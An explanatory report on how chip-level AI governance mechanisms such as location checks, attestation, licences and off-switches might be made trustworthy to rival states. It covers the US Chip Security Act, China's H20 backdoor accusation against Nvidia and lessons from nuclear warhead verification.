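# Designing chip-level AI governance mechanisms that rival states can both trust

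## What is a chip-level mechanism, and what must each side be able to trust?

A chip-level mechanism is a function in an AI chip, or in equipment attached to it, that reports on or limits the chip's use. A modest one reports to a distant government where the chip is or how much work it has done. A stronger one slows or stops the chip. Researchers propose such functions because states may want to agree on limits to AI development, and no state will keep to such limits for long if it cannot check that its rivals do the same. The state whose chips are checked is the host, and the state or body that checks them is the inspector. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that each party to a mutual agreement is both. Most existing mechanisms, however, grew out of American export controls, under which one country inspects and others host.

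The chips are AI accelerators, processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Many people still call them GPUs, after the graphics processing units they descend from. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip in this literature, has 80 billion transistors. Developers of the largest models link thousands of accelerators, sometimes more than 100,000, through very fast connections in a data centre so that the whole cluster works on one model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and that a facility drawing 10 megawatts holds about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. Accelerators are the easiest part of AI development to count and control because they are physical objects from a handful of factories, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms across a border in seconds.

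### The main mechanisms

Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. Servers at known places, called landmarks, send the chip a random challenge over the internet. The chip signs the challenge with a key that no other chip holds, and the server times the round trip. An answer that arrives after 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 kilometres away, or about 1,000 if it travelled through optical fibre. Each landmark's limit draws a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ways to cheat. A host can delay its answers, but this only makes the chip look farther away, and an inspector can treat an unexplained delay as suspicious. Making the chip look nearer takes more effort. The host can use a private fibre line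 to avoid the detours that the inspector's formula allows for in ordinary internet traffic.

Location checking is the mechanism closest to everyday use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The check works only after somebody installs and connects the chip, so it misses diversion during shipping. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre chips must prove where the hardware is, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the companies have to run an Nvidia tool called Fleet Intelligence and that Nvidia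 will also send people to inspect the sites.

Attestation is a statement, signed with a chip's own key, that identifies the chip and the software it is running. Usage metering adds a count, also signed by the chip, of work done, which can cover clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy or data moved to memory. The H100 already has counters for several of these, but its makers meant them for debugging. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them weak against a determined host because firmware can access them.

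A licensing scheme combines a meter with a throttle. The issuer signs a digital licence for a set amount of work, and the chip checks the signature using a public key stored in memory that the chip's owner cannot alter. Each licence identifies one chip and has a higher number than the one before, so the owner cannot use it on another chip or use it twice. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down. In one scheme that Ansari describes, the chip slows to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processor features in a similar way.

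An off-switch can be as simple as a single command. The most detailed design instead spreads thousands of tiny circuits across the chip, each of which blocks a piece of essential logic unless it receives fresh authorisation. Ten thousand such circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would use half of one per cent of an H100's transistors. A licence that the issuer declines to renew has much the same effect, so a host has reason to treat licensing as an off-switch too.

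Proposals for AI treaties often include mechanisms from this list. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include verification functions on the chip, three include licences enforced by firmware, and four include kill-switches. Seven also call for human inspectors on site.

### From power-on to a signed report

All of these mechanisms depend on the same chain of steps, which starts in the factory. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip and records the matching public key. It also writes a small program into memory that nobody can change afterwards. The key and the program belong to the chip's root of trust, the small part that checks everything loaded after it.

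When the owner switches the chip on, the fixed program runs first. It checks the vendor's digital signature before loading the firmware, which is the low-level software that runs the chip's internal controllers. To make a signature, the vendor computes a short fingerprint of the firmware, called a hash, and transforms it with a private signing key. Anyone with the vendor's public key can then confirm that the signature is genuine and that the firmware has not changed. If the check fails, the chip does not start. This process is called secure boot. As each layer of software loads, the chip also stores that layer's hash.

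The inspector, who may be far away, sends the chip a random number. The chip puts this number in a report with the stored hashes and other data, such as a meter reading, and signs the report with its secret key. The inspector checks the signature against the public key on record, compares the hashes with a list of approved firmware, and confirms that the report contains the random number, which shows that the host did not replay an old report. Repeating the exchange every few seconds leaves the host little time to alter the hardware unnoticed.

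A valid signature shows only that a holder of the chip's key signed the report. The inspector must still assume that nobody has copied the key and that the circuits behave as designed. The signature also doesn't show the host that the approved firmware is harmless, because a chip can truthfully attest that it is running firmware that contains a spying function.

The chip signs its reports with a secret key, which the machine's owner must never be able to read. The vendor holds a separate key for signing firmware, and anyone who has that key can change the behaviour of every chip that accepts the vendor's updates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the vendor normally approves firmware, but that it may be feasible to give the inspector this power instead. That would reassure the inspector but leave the host in a worse position.

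### Five demands

"Trust" in such a device covers five separate demands, and a design can meet some of them while failing the rest.

| Demand | Who makes it | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The report is true | Mainly the inspector | The host copies a chip's key and signs false reports with it |
| Nothing else leaks | The host | The report also carries details of a model or of military work |
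| The mechanism does nothing else | The host | A function presented as a meter can also shut the chip down |
| Nobody can change it alone later | Both | One side installs firmware that the other has never seen |
| Nobody can misuse the authority behind it | Mainly the host | A licence issuer withholds licences during a trade dispute |

The last demand is separate from the ban on hidden functions, though the two are easy to confuse. A host might knowingly accept an off-switch that is written into a treaty and shown in the published design, and still fear that the holder will use it for some purpose the treaty never mentioned. Inspecting the chip cannot settle that worry, because it concerns the people with the keys. Ansari makes a related point that the main objection to remote disablement is political, and that many states would reject a switch controlled by one government. The same hardware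 can also support a milder arrangement. Baker and colleagues suggest that a few of the host's own chips could issue the licences while the inspector watches the traffic to and from them. The inspector would see every licence but could not refuse one.

The host also has some interest in true reports, since a false alarm could halt its work or put it under suspicion. But the job of making sure reports are true falls mostly on the inspector, and it is hard. Chip designers have traditionally protected the user from outsiders, whereas here, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the user is a possible attacker with physical possession of the chip and as much time as it wants.

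This reversal explains why a feature that satisfies one side so often alarms the other. An inspector needs a secret key that the host cannot read, so the host has to run a sealed compartment inside its own machines. Encryption stops the host from forging outgoing messages, but also from reading them. A precise location check gives the inspector good evidence, but it may also reveal a military host's sensitive sites. Some designs wipe their keys or blow internal fuses when they detect an intrusion. To the host, that is a self-destruct device that might go off by accident, and in a cluster of thousands of chips, even a low rate of false alarms would interrupt training.

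Updates cause the sharpest conflict. People keep finding flaws in security hardware. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in the confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies of Intel and its competitor AMD. An inspector will want to patch such flaws quickly, but a host that accepts quick patches from abroad can no longer be sure that the mechanism will stay as agreed. If nobody can patch anything, the first serious flaw may leave the inspector with reports it cannot trust.

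### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware-level mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Some are not chip-level functions, such as cloud companies' billing records. The scale has four steps. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working prototype or product, and a "near-term" one needs engineering but no new research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept.

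| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Location checks in software, chip registries, attestation with today's commercial features |
| Requires R&D | On-chip metering, proof of how a model was trained, attestation that resists a state, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

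Ansari lists six core mechanisms for a multilateral treaty, four of which still require R&D: on-chip metering, proof of training, off-switches, and verifiable records from a separate guarantee processor that watches the AI chip. The other two, physical inspection and supply-chain controls, are mature, and neither depends on a trustworthy chip.

Timing makes the gap worse. Ansari adopts an earlier estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to carry the new functions. Work begun in 2026 would therefore reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. A few governments can insist on new features because chipmaking is concentrated, but Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode as early as 2032 or last until about 2036.

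These grades are one author's reading of published work, so they would miss secret or in-house progress. Where sources disagreed, Ansari gave the lower grade. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful and think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years of serious effort. The two views are largely compatible, because Harack and colleagues rely on purpose-built checking hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified, and need less from the AI chips themselves. A bigger limitation of the grades is that they mostly measure whether engineers can build a mechanism. A location check can therefore be nearly ready for an inspector to use and still offer a rival host very little. Ansari grades political feasibility separately only for remote disablement, where the grade drops from "requires R&D" to "speculative".

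### Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing

Hardware can have three kinds of protection against a host that attacks it. O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-proof measures as ones that no relevant attacker can defeat with the skills and money available. Tamper-resistant measures stop some attackers by making an attack harder or more expensive. Tamper-evident measures let an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but do not prevent it.

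Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for a treaty because different attackers have different abilities. Companies that want to dodge fees or reporting will mostly try software tricks, which signed firmware and secure boot can block. Well-funded groups outside government can go further, for example by reading a key from tiny variations in power use or by disrupting a check with a jolt of voltage. Against both, the hardware only has to make cheating cost more than complying. States can do far more, because their laboratories can open a chip, probe it and rewire it with a beam of ions. But they have to do this one chip at a time, so a state that wanted to cheat on a large scale would have to repeat the work thousands of times. Ansari therefore considers it enough that an attack leaves marks someone can find, and compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which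 aims to detect cheating and has no power to disable a nuclear plant remotely.

Tamper evidence also suits the host better, since a seal that shows damage need not destroy anything. But someone has to inspect the chips, so Baker and colleagues pair tamper-evident secure boot with random inspections. If a host has altered 1% of its chips, and inspectors can recognise an altered chip, a random sample of 300 will include at least one about 95% of the time. If the host has altered only five chips out of 100,000, a sample of that size will find one about 1.5% of the time.

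So the argument is strong for rules that a host can break only by altering many chips, such as a meter on every accelerator. It is weaker for rules that a host can break by altering a few. For example, O'Gara and colleagues describe how a handful of compromised devices could pass training results between clusters that are supposed to stay separate. Harack and colleagues say that one modified part inside a protected group of chips might expose large amounts of secret data, and that sampling cannot guard against this. Tamper evidence also deters a host only if the host minds being caught. A state about to abandon the agreement openly would lose nothing by breaking the seals, though the inspector would learn of it.

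Seals and visits reveal only what happens after a chip leaves the factory. Ansari regards a backdoor added during design, packaging or manufacture as the more serious threat from a state, because it would spread through a whole production run. The inspector's side could add one to American-designed chips used by a Chinese host, and the host's side could add one to Chinese-made chips that an American inspector has to check.

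## Why does China distrust the existing mechanisms?

China has accused an American company of selling it chips with a backdoor. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia made weak enough to sell in China under American export rules. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied the charge. But by then American researchers and members of Congress had spent eighteen months publicly discussing how to build location checks and licences into exported chips, and China was the country they most wanted to keep the chips from.

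### Built to enforce export controls

The phrase "on-chip governance mechanisms" comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report proposed fitting every high-performance data-centre chip with a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

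CNAS also wanted users to be able to prove what they had done with a chip, using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. Software running there could confirm, for example, how much computation a training run had used without revealing sensitive data to the inspector. CNAS argued that none of this required secret monitoring or insecure back doors.

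The benefits CNAS described would go mostly to the United States. It named export-control enforcement as an especially promising near-term use and listed international agreements among the later ones. Better enforcement would let Washington replace broad bans with narrower rules, so American chip companies would lose fewer sales. Chinese buyers could also benefit, because CNAS suggested that the US government could reward companies for adding the features by making it easier to export to lower-risk customers in China.

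But CNAS gave China no part in the design. It asked the White House to set up a working group led by NIST, the American standards agency, with some staff from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. American diplomats would discuss the mechanisms with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which all matter to the chip supply chain. CNAS also recommended working closely on international agreements with "like-minded allies" such as the United Kingdom and the European Union.

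Some details would worry a rival host even more than the licences. Users would have to install security patches, and CNAS suggested that Washington could deliver changes in its export rules as software updates. It also pointed out that governments could require the features now and leave them unused until a new threat appeared. The rules governing a chip could therefore change after a Chinese company had bought it.

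### From proposal to defence bill

Congress took up the idea in spring 2025. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips after sale was readily available and that Nvidia's products already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Nvidia said publicly at the time that it could not track its products after selling them.

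Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill would have required location verification within 180 days, followed by a study of whether further security measures were feasible. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Washington think tank CSIS asked whether such measures would preserve or erode global trust in American technology.

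The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" as one enabled by software, firmware or hardware, or as a physical security mechanism. The Commerce Department would choose from about four options, including periodic on-site audits and timed location checks (pings), and one would be enough. The mechanism therefore need not be on the chip, since an auditor counting chips in a warehouse could qualify. The chosen mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the chips, as far as existing techniques made that practicable.

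The committee also gave the department a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The text submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June kept that deadline and covers chips sent to foreign countries in general.

In July, Senate leaders planned to add the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), posted by Senator Banks's office. They also planned to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write existing limits on sales of the most advanced chips into law, and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), published by Political Wire, reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December 2026. Congress had still not settled the final text of the defence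 bill.

The plan to put all three bills in the defence bill makes it harder to present location checks as neutral. Senator Banks's office describes the three as priorities for lawmakers who want to "starve China of AI chips". Beijing responded to the bills together, in a complaint about the plan described in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

American chipmakers opposed the Chip Security Act for other reasons. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own staff said in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026) relays his account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we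 can do this." Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the story.

Foster's account is one person's recollection of private meetings, but there is other evidence that tracking is feasible. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built such a tool. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes it as an optional update that uses the chips' existing security features and times their communications.

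The argument that location checks are feasible also makes it harder to reassure China. The CAIS Action Fund argues that the checks need only a software update, because modern accelerators can already attest to their configuration. This makes the bill seem practical in Congress, but a Chinese data-centre operator could conclude that its existing chips are one update away from reporting their location. Foster has also returned to his original plan. Newsroom America reports that he intends to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a verified operating licence before they can connect.

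### What location checks can do

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied whether location checks would help American enforcement. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, about the results. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but the number is very uncertain because investigators know only about the schemes they have caught.

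The team compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others, including satellite positioning and guesses based on the networks a chip connects to, were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

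The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In every one, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. Feldgoise nonetheless said that pinging has serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious cases.

A location check can flag a chip that is outside its approved location and give investigators a lead. It also makes smuggling more expensive, because smugglers have to pay to get around it. Feldgoise said that nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter, and that no enforcement system could prevent all of it.

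For an agreement on AI development, the more basic problem with the technique is that an inspector who knows which building a chip is in still does not know what the chip is computing. CSET was also testing usefulness to an American regulator, and none of its four criteria concerns whether a chip's owner can confirm that the mechanism does only what it should. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner supporting the bill argues that companies would have to detect and report possible diversions but would not have to give up proprietary information or customer data. That limits what else could leak but does not help a host that regards the location itself as sensitive.

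### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the "backdoor" risks of its H20 chip and hand over supporting documents. The administration cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and statements by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It said it was acting to protect Chinese users' network and data security.

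The point about lawmakers was true, as the Chip Security Act had been before the House for eleven weeks. The point about experts was partly true. The administration did not name them, but Foster and the specialists Reuters interviewed had said much the same about tracking. "Mature" overstated how ready remote shutdown was. CNAS had found that existing chips contained only some of the parts its design needed, and it expected the necessary security work to take at least 18 months, but it thought vendors could put a rudimentary licence on exported chips much sooner through a firmware update.

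Neither reason was evidence about the H20. The administration did not describe any test of the chip, suspicious network traffic or hidden circuit. It had established that influential Americans wanted such functions and that some of the technology existed, and it inferred from this that Nvidia might already have installed them.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Five days after the summons, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer statement that also denied the chips had kill switches or spyware. He argued, to Congress as much as to Beijing, that such features would be dangerous in any chip because hackers could exploit them. Neither reply let China check the claims itself, and a manufacturer's word is weak evidence about a function that its government might have ordered it to keep secret.

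Events in Washington soon made the denial harder to accept. On 5 August a senior official said the government was discussing "software or physical changes" to improve location tracking, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Later that month Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. The targets included products from Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers suggest that American agencies were willing to track chips covertly, but they travelled with the cargo, so they are not evidence about the H20's circuits.

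Nvidia's later location tool, Fleet Intelligence, shows that the hardware allows more tracking than the company's earlier public statements implied. It still does not prove the Chinese allegation, because customers install it themselves and know it is there. Nvidia introduced it as an option for customers who wanted to monitor their own chips, and less than a year later made it compulsory for some foreign customers. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* adds that the tool can supply evidence for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls, and that it already covers more than 100,000 chips.

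### Security fear or industrial policy

China also had commercial reasons to complain about the H20, and both governments were using AI chips to bargain. China wants its companies to buy Chinese accelerators, and the summons came about two weeks after Nvidia announced that Washington would let it resume H20 sales. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China, according to TechRepublic's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*.

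Commentary from Chinese state media mixed the two motives. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote in August 2025 that the H20 was unsafe. It also made points unrelated to backdoors, saying that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly and reminding readers that they could choose not to buy it.

China's purchases since then are difficult to explain by a fear of backdoors alone. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reportedly told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Yet in January 2026 China allowed three large technology companies to buy the H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The H200 is more powerful than the H20 and belongs to the same generation of Nvidia chips. Anyone who believed Nvidia had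 hidden a backdoor in the H20 would have had the same reason to suspect the H200.

Beijing then limited how many H200s could be imported. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting to go to the mainland. Several major internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000, but the government had not approved large-scale imports. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that American permission to sell H200s did not appear to have changed China's drive to build its own AI hardware and software.

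Rationing is consistent with a government protecting its chipmakers while its AI companies are short of computing power, but it could also be a sensible way to manage a security risk. An off-switch would be a nuisance if it were in 10,000 chips at an internet company, but a strategic weakness if it were in most of the country's accelerators. The two motives also support each other, because a country that makes its own chips has less to fear from foreign off-switches or export bans.

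China's specific charge against Nvidia's H20 chip looks more like bargaining than a security finding. China made it without evidence, at a commercially useful moment, and later allowed in a more capable Nvidia chip. China has better grounds for its broader fear of hidden functions in American chips. American lawmakers have said publicly that they want to track chips and license their operation, and Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to run a tracking tool. A better-designed mechanism might ease this fear, but it would not remove China's interest in selling its own chips.

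### The complaints and the five demands

China's complaints are about what the mechanisms could do to a host. They correspond to only some of the five demands.

| Demand | China's stated complaint | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The report is true | None | American officials have this worry, because smugglers may try to fake a chip's location |
| Nothing else leaks | Nvidia's chips could track Chinese users and endanger their data | No public evidence about the H20, though Nvidia has since released a location tool |
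| The mechanism does nothing else | The H20 may contain a backdoor | No public evidence, and Nvidia denies it |
| Nobody can change it alone later | Not among the reasons for the summons | CNAS proposed compulsory firmware updates |
| Nobody can misuse the authority behind it | Someone could shut chips down remotely, and American chip curbs threaten supply chains | CNAS proposed licences that a regulator could decline to renew, and Foster plans a licensing law |

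China's silence about firmware updates is surprising, because a complete examination of the H20 in July 2025 could have shown whether the chip contained a backdoor then, but could not have ruled out one in Nvidia's next firmware release.

In 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration raised the possibility that Nvidia had hidden a remote shutdown function in its chips. Under a law like the one Foster plans, the power to withhold a licence would be public, so China's objection would be entirely about who held that power.

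## How can a nuclear host and inspector both trust one instrument?

Nvidia had no way to prove to China that the H20 was free of hidden functions. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s. They want an instrument that both the inspector and the host can trust to confirm that a closed container holds a real nuclear warhead without revealing the warhead's design.

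Treaties have so far avoided this problem. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, explain that US-Russian agreements count missile silos, submarines and bombers, and attribute an agreed number of warheads to each. A future treaty might limit all warheads, including those in storage. Inspectors would then have to check individual weapons, because a state could otherwise dismantle dummies and keep the real warheads.

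Inspectors cannot open a warhead's container, because the design is secret. A nuclear state that showed it to inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons would also break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Measuring the gamma rays and neutrons that the warhead's plutonium and uranium give off is risky too. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo report in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that British researchers found an expert might be able to work out design details from the raw measurements.

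The final report of a 1967 American field test, quoted in FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, warned that inspections in existing facilities would reveal many classified details "even at the lowest level of intrusion". During the test, the team playing the host also tampered with a measuring instrument, which misled the inspectors about how much material the plant had produced. Cliff and colleagues put the detection rate for such tricks at only 4%, but at that rate a host that cheated 20 times would have a 56% chance of being caught at least once.

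### Two checks that conflict

The inspector has to establish that the instrument works as declared and shows true results, which is called equipment authentication. The host has to establish that the instrument cannot leak secrets, which is called host certification. Either is fairly easy to do without the other. An inspector could trust an instrument it had built and never let out of its sight, but the host would worry that it contained a hidden recorder. If the host built the instrument, the inspector would worry that it was rigged to always show a pass.

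The host and inspector cannot both trust an instrument if they take turns examining it in private, because whoever goes last can tamper with it. The host can swap a component after the inspector's tests, or the inspector can add a transmitter after the host's security check. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, therefore expect each side to insist on the last private inspection, which only one can have.

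The inspector also cannot check the instrument after it has measured a real warhead, because it may then contain secrets and the host will not let it leave. Testing it beforehand can miss tampering. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns of a "hidden switch" that makes an instrument behave correctly in tests but give altered results in real use. Geelhood (2001) gives the example of a feature that responds to an outside signal, which an ordinary test would miss unless the host sent the signal during the test.

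The two sides agree on most of the design. MacArthur and colleagues found that both want a simple, modular and fully documented instrument with as few functions as possible. Neither will accept a "black box", a part it does not fully understand. Their priorities differ mainly because the instrument sits in the host's building. The host worries most about secrets leaking through a fault or staying in memory after the instrument is switched off, while the inspector needs seals that show whether anyone has touched it overnight.

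### How an information barrier works

An information barrier receives secret measurements and releases only an agreed answer. The host places a closed container beside a radiation detector. Each kind of plutonium atom, or isotope, emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a gamma-ray detector can identify the material. A neutron counter can help estimate its mass.

A processor in a sealed enclosure compares the detector's readings with limits that both sides have agreed. A one-way link, such as an optical fibre, carries the result to a simple display, which shows a green light if the object passed and a red light if it failed. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and Finney, 2012) reproduces a design with a "security watchdog" that reacts if, for example, somebody opens the enclosure. The instrument that Britain and Norway later built deleted all its data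 as soon as the light came on.

Even the length of the measurement can reveal how strong a radiation source is, because a stronger source produces enough counts sooner. The instrument can hide this by always waiting for an agreed period before showing its result.

The processor can test the object for attributes, which are general properties such as containing more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. Or it can compare the object's radiation with a template, a stored radiation measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real. Attribute tests are easier to set up because the instrument stores no secret data and the two sides can try it on ordinary reference material. But a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass the simplest ones. Template tests are harder to cheat, as Yan and Glaser note, but the inspector must first obtain a genuine warhead for comparison, perhaps by choosing one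 from a deployed missile. The host must then store the template without revealing or changing it.

### Procedures that let both sides check

MacArthur and colleagues proposed a way for each side to do its check without giving the other an unsupervised last turn:

1. Both sides design the instrument together, and each keeps a reference copy.
2. The host makes several identical units and certifies them.
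3. The inspector picks one unit at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
4. The inspector takes apart the units it took home and compares them with the agreed design.
5. The two sides test the chosen unit together at the host's site.
6. They use it on the warhead.

The inspector never has private access to the unit that measures the warhead. But the inspector can examine other units in private, and the host cannot know in advance which unit will be used for the measurement.

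Suppose the host makes ten units, and the inspector randomly picks one to use in the inspection and another to take home and check. If the host alters all ten, the inspector will find an altered one. If the host alters only one, there is a 10% chance that the inspector will use it in the inspection. The host does best by altering five. The unit used in the inspection then has a 50% chance of being altered, and if it is, the unit taken home has a five-in-nine chance of being clean, so the host has about a 28% chance of cheating undetected. If the inspector takes three units home, the host's best chance drops to about 13%.

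These odds assume that the inspector can recognise an altered unit. A Princeton-led paper in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) warned that some hardware Trojans, hidden malicious changes to a chip's circuits, were then undetectable. These Trojans alter only the silicon's chemical treatment, not the visible wiring. A Trojan might also activate only in conditions the inspector's laboratory does not reproduce.

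Buying parts anonymously reduces this risk because a supplier that does not know who the customer is has less chance to send a doctored part. Tolk recommends such "blind buys" for compilers as well as chips, because a compiler, which turns readable code into machine instructions, could insert a hidden function. American laboratories used both blind buying and random selection when they built a prototype between 2005 and 2008.

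The procedure also depends on joint custody. Both sides have to track the chosen unit until the inspection, using seals and enclosures that show tampering, and the inspector has to guard the other units on their way home. MacArthur and colleagues admit that this could become cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody understood the practicalities well. The joint test on site is also difficult because the inspector would like to measure a source unknown to the host, but the test needs kilograms of plutonium in a building that the host controls. The whole procedure also depends on both governments wanting the treaty to work, and MacArthur and colleagues set aside the case in which one does not.

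A newer design divides the instrument between the host and the inspector. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) calls the part that processes secret measurements the "red side" and the part that communicates the result the "black side". The host supplies the red side's hardware, and the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it. Each party also has its own black side, so neither has to read the result from the other's equipment.

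The host can then be confident that the circuits handling its secrets contain no foreign transmitter, and the inspector knows how the instrument should calculate the answer. But each can still try to cheat with its own part. The host could build circuits that run the inspector's firmware wrongly when they receive a signal. The inspector could write firmware that encodes secret data in its answers or their timing, so the host still needs to read the code and restrict what can leave the red side. The design makes each side's checking easier but has not replaced it, and it is still a concept.

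### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 on a way for the agency to inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons. After nearly 200 meetings, they had a prototype information barrier based on three attributes. The object had to contain plutonium, have no more than one part of the isotope plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, and exceed an agreed minimum mass.

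The group considered two ways for the agency to gain confidence in the equipment. The agency could build the instrument and let the states review it, but this might take 18 months. Or the states could build several copies, and the agency could take one away to examine while the rest stayed under seal. The group preferred the second option, but the initiative ended before it settled the question. The initiative's working group reported that no technical problem prevented inspections. That judgement is more convincing for protecting the host's secrets than for authenticating the inspector's equipment.

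Politics also helped to end it. The Americans wanted to submit whole plutonium cores, known as pits, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the agency asked for permission to negotiate an agreement but did not get it, and new governments in both countries had other priorities.

In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian officials an instrument that tested for six attributes. The United States has certified only one information barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, and the visitors had no way to authenticate it, as Glaser, Barak and colleagues note in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020). Russian scientists later finished an instrument with American support and demonstrated it in the closed city of Sarov in June 2009, using plutonium samples of several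 kilograms. MacArthur and colleagues considered that project more an exploration of joint development than a true example of it.

China has relevant experience too. In 2011 one of its weapons laboratories completed its own information barrier, which also tests for six plutonium attributes.

### The UK-Norway Initiative

In 2007, Britain and Norway began working on this problem together, the first time a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons had done so. They agreed on one design, and each built a prototype from standard commercial parts (Hoibraten 2011). The prototypes at first detected cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for plutonium, so that no real weapons data would be at risk.

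In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear state called Torland, and British inspectors represented a country called Luvania. The inspectors followed a mock bomb through its dismantlement and used the information barrier four times, getting the expected result each time. They reported high confidence that they had tracked the declared objects throughout.

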